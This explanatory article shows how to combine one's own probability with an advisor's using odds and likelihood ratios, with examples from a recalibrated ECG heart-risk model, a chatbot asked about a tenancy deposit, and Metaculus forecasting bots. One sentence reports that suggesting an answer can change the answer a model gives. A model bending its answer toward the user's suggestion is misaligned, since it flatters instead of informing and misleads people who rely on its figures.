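The standard rule for combining two opinions uses odds, as temperature scaling does. A 40% chance is odds of 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67. The rule is

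new odds = own odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the advisor is to give a particular figure if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gives a claim a 40% chance, which is odds of 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67, and an advisor says 90%. If the advisor is well calibrated, has evidence separate from that person's, and is judging a kind of claim that is true half the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. The new odds are 0.67 × 9 = 6, which is a probability of 6 ÷ 7, or 86%.

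The answer changes a lot with the advisor's record:

| When the advisor says 90% | Likelihood ratio | 40% becomes | Weight on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such claims come true 90% of the time | 9 | 86% | 0.91 |
| Such claims come true 75% of the time | 3 | 67% | 0.53 |
| The advisor says it equally often of true and false claims | 1 | 40% | 0 |

An AI chooses between two answers, marks every choice 90%, and is right 75% of the time. It belongs in the middle row because its choice of answer is informative but its percentage isn't.

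Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, proposed a family of rules of this kind and showed that they agree with standard probability theory if a person's expectations about what others will report take a particular simple form. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Updating on the evidence of others*, explain that multiplying odds in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. So two people with separate evidence who both say 70% should move up to 84%, whereas averaging would leave them at 70%.

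### Evidence that both already have

Multiplying odds counts any shared evidence twice. Suppose a doctor and a computer model both know that 16% of patients like this one have a weak heart, and neither knows anything else. Multiplying their odds gives a risk of 3.5%, although neither has any reason to go below 16%. The remedy is to divide by the odds that the shared evidence supports:

new odds = own odds × advisor's odds ÷ odds from shared evidence

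The base rate is part of the shared evidence. When a claim starts out as likely to be true as false, the prior odds are 1, so the first example could leave them out.

Suppose the person at 40% and the advisor at 90% have read the same article, which on its own supports odds of 3. The advisor's other evidence is worth only 9 ÷ 3 = 3, so the person should move to 67% instead of 86%. If the advisor's 90% comes entirely from the article, the person should stay at 40%. Shared evidence can therefore reduce the weight of the advisor's figure as much as overconfidence does, even if the advisor is perfectly calibrated.

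An advisor who has all of the person's evidence and more is an exception, because the person has nothing to add and should adopt the advisor's corrected figure. The survey *Learning from Experts* (2008) reports that the statistician Lindley similarly defined a calibrated expert as one whose probability the decision-maker adopts.

It also helps if the advisor makes different mistakes from the person being advised. For one experiment, *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) calculates how much participants could learn from an advisor's agreement or disagreement. An advisor with the opposite bias to the participant's scored 15.78, compared with 14.63 for one who shared it.

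### A clinical risk model corrected on local patients

EchoNext-Mini is a publicly released AI model that estimates a patient's risk of 11 heart conditions from their age, sex and electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 45,878 patients at a different hospital from the one that supplied its training data. The study compared the model's risk estimates with the results of later heart ultrasounds, then tried two corrections. One used only the rate of each condition in the training data. The other, Platt scaling, was fitted on some of the local patients and tested on the rest.

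| Condition | Patients who had it | Average risk as released | Corrected with training rates | Corrected on local patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pumping | 16.0% | 39.9% | 21.6% | 16.0% |
| Narrowed aortic valve | 5.1% | 40.4% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| Weak right ventricle | 5.8% | 35.6% | 11.3% | 5.8% |
| Fluid around the heart | 0.6% | 38.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Any of the 11 conditions | 47.2% | 44.4% | 46.1% | 47.2% |

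For weak pumping, the released figures had a squared error 30% larger than the error from giving every patient a risk of 16%. After the local correction, the error was about 24% smaller than that baseline. The model was always fairly good at ranking patients, with an 84% chance of giving a higher figure to a patient with weak pumping than to one without. The same overestimates appeared in the model's own test data, so the new hospital didn't cause them.

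The correction based on training rates multiplies the released odds by the odds of having the condition. Its success suggests that the model scores each condition roughly as if half of all patients had it. With a base rate of 16%, or odds of 0.19, a released figure of 90% becomes odds of 9 × 0.19 = 1.71, a risk of 63%. Suppose a doctor has already put the patient's risk at 40% from the history and examination. Both estimates include the base rate, so the combined odds are

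0.67 × 1.71 ÷ 0.19 = 6

or 86%. A doctor who forgot to divide by the base rate would get 53%, because the calculation would count the rarity of the condition twice. If the doctor's 40% already took account of the patient's age and ECG, and those supplied a factor of 3, the right answer would be 67%.

Suppose a cardiologist looks at the same ECG and also says 90%. Few cardiologists could show how 45,878 of their estimates turned out, or have a formula fitted to correct them, so the model's corrected figure deserves more weight as a reading of the ECG. But the cardiologist may have noticed that the patient is breathless, which the model can't take into account.

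*Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* illustrates how such a comparison might turn out. A model and two groups of blood specialists predicted whether a genetic test would find a disease-causing mutation. The model had a 77% chance of ranking a positive case above a negative one, compared with 78% for the doctors who had ordered the tests and 72% for independent doctors, with wide margins of error. The doctors had met patients and read notes that the model couldn't use. Two advisors can therefore be about equally good for partly different reasons, and combining them helps most when this happens.

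The correction needs to use data from local patients. *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models* found that one model was adequately calibrated at only 3 of 47 other hospitals, and two others at 9 each. In *A machine learning model for in-hospital mortality prediction*, researchers corrected a model using its original patients and then tested it on local patients. The reported values imply that, for the local patients, a stated risk of 50% meant an actual risk of about 18% before the correction and still only about 25% after it.

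It isn't obvious how local the data should be. *Against reflexive recalibration* notes that patients in London may differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris. A single hospital may also have too few cases, a problem that *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* examines. The training rates are a useful fallback, but with them the average predicted risk of a weak right ventricle was still nearly twice the true rate.

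All of Otabor and colleagues' patients had been sent for an ultrasound, so the corrected figures would probably be too high for healthy people at a routine check-up. The study also didn't compare the model with cardiologists or test whether patients did better when doctors used it.

A hospital can watch for signs that it is relying on a model too much. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service for further tests, while the first human reader flagged 3.8%. The researchers reset the threshold after about two weeks, and the AI's rate fell to 6.7%. Results varied so much from week to week that a gradual change would have been hard to spot.

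Staff also need to count errors in the way they encounter them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that 14.5% of the hospital stays flagged by a sepsis model involved sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but only about 4% of individual alerts were correct. The 4% figure is the relevant one for a nurse who responds to each alert.

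### A general chatbot asked for a percentage

Suppose a tenant thinks there is a 40% chance that the landlord must return a deposit, and a chatbot gives it 90%. Without a track record for the chatbot, the tenant can't tell whether to move to 86%, move to 67% or stay at 40%.

The chatbot's reliability matters when the chance needed to justify acting lies between 40% and 86%. If acting is worthwhile at any chance above 30%, the tenant should act despite doubts about the chatbot's reliability. If acting requires a 95% chance, as in the example of the $950 mistake, even a perfectly calibrated 90% isn't enough, and the tenant should check the answer elsewhere.

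In that case the tenant can estimate the likelihood ratio directly. A simple test is to ask the chatbot about 20 true statements about tenancy law and 20 false ones, each in a separate conversation. If it gives about 90% to 15 of the true statements and 5 of the false ones, the likelihood ratio is 15 ÷ 5 = 3, and the tenant should move to 67%. This estimate is rough: with 3 false statements instead of 5, the tenant would move to 77%, and with 8, to 56%. The tenant should leave their own opinion out of the questions, since Tran found that suggesting an answer could change the one a model gives.

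A friend who works in housing and says "I'm 90% sure" has probably never taken such a test. But the friend may lose some of the tenant's trust if they are wrong, which is a reason to believe them according to the commitment account. They can also say whether they have dealt with a similar case. An untested chatbot therefore deserves less weight than a friend with relevant experience. A chatbot that has done well on similar questions may deserve more weight than the friend, especially if the friend is guessing.

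The chatbot has learned from far more text than the tenant could read, so much of its evidence may be new to them. But if it searched the web and found the page the tenant had already read, its 90% adds little. Running the same model again also adds little separate evidence.

The closest test of current models comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems, or bots. It enters ordinary language models, giving each a news summary and a standard prompt that asks for a percentage. In the January to April 2026 tournament, none of them finished in the top ten of 173 bots, and only one made the top 20. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's research, reports a similar result for fall 2025, when the five best purpose-built systems beat their ordinary equivalents by 5 to 11 points per question.

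A forecasting system's good record therefore doesn't carry over to a chatbot that uses the same underlying model. These tests also covered future events, not questions like the tenant's. There is no up-to-date count, by subject, of how often claims turn out to be true when chatbots give them a certain percentage in ordinary conversations.

Users can check the figure by counting how many of the chatbot's 90% answers turn out to be wrong. If the figure is accurate, about 2 of 20 should be wrong, and 6 or more would be wrong only about 1% of the time. It is also a bad sign if a user always ends up at the chatbot's figure, whatever they thought beforehand.

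### A forecasting system with a public record

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots in Metaculus's latest tournament. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.935). The bots had been much further behind a year earlier:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
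|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On this evidence, a forecast from the bot team deserves about as much weight as one from the team of professionals. The test was fairly demanding. The questions were about the future, so the bots couldn't have learned the answers in training, and in the spring tournament Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from them. The bots' makers were competing for prize money, so they stood to lose from a confident mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 from a separate public record, comparing AI with people selected for excellent forecasting.

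But the tie was achieved by a team forecast that combined ten bots, not by any one of them. Wilson found that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Adding more bots didn't help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08. A tie in average score can also hide differences on particular questions. In spring, according to Metaculus, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

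A forecasting system's figure should carry less weight with someone who has already seen the evidence behind it. Suppose an investor with inside knowledge of an industry gives a merger a 40% chance, having already taken account of a prediction market at 75%. A system that has also seen the market gives 90%. The system's odds are 9 to 1 and the market's are 3 to 1, so the system's other evidence multiplies the odds by 3. Applying that to the investor's odds of 2 to 3 gives 2 to 1, so the investor should move only to 67%.

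Even that may be too far. *The copier line* examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that 442 scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. If a system's departures from the market are mostly noise, someone who has seen the price should ignore them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does, even when the news doesn't justify it. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the argument. *Not So Fast* also points out that Metaculus's questions are short-term, which makes the results weaker evidence about what will happen in ten years.

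The combination rule depends on how often a bot's 90% forecasts come true, which the published scores don't show. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that recalibration significantly improved earlier bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions, though by only 0.016, so those bots' figures probably needed some correction.

A near-certain forecast on a question that is still open is one sign of trouble. Bots sometimes treat an open question as settled, and one such error can wipe out a season's gains. A declining score on new questions is another sign, and can happen as the model's training data gets older.

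### Comparing the three advisors

These are the results for someone who starts at 40% and gets a figure of 90%, using the numbers in the examples:

| Advisor | 40% becomes | Compared with a human colleague who says 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical model, corrected for the base rate | 86%, or 67% if the doctor has already considered some of the same evidence | More weight for reading the ECG, less for knowing the patient |
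| Chatbot, untested | Somewhere from 40% to 86% | Less weight than a colleague with relevant experience |
| Chatbot, tested on similar questions | 67% | Possibly more weight than a colleague nobody has tested |
| Forecasting system, if the user has seen the market price | 67% at most | About the same weight as a professional forecaster, for short-term questions |

Often the human colleague and the AI are both available. If both say 90%, both are well calibrated and all the evidence is separate, someone who starts at 40% should move to 98%. If the colleague saw the AI's figure first and went along with it, there is only one opinion, and the person should stop at 86%, so it is better to ask the colleague before showing them the AI's answer. This is becoming harder to arrange, since even professional forecasters now use language models.
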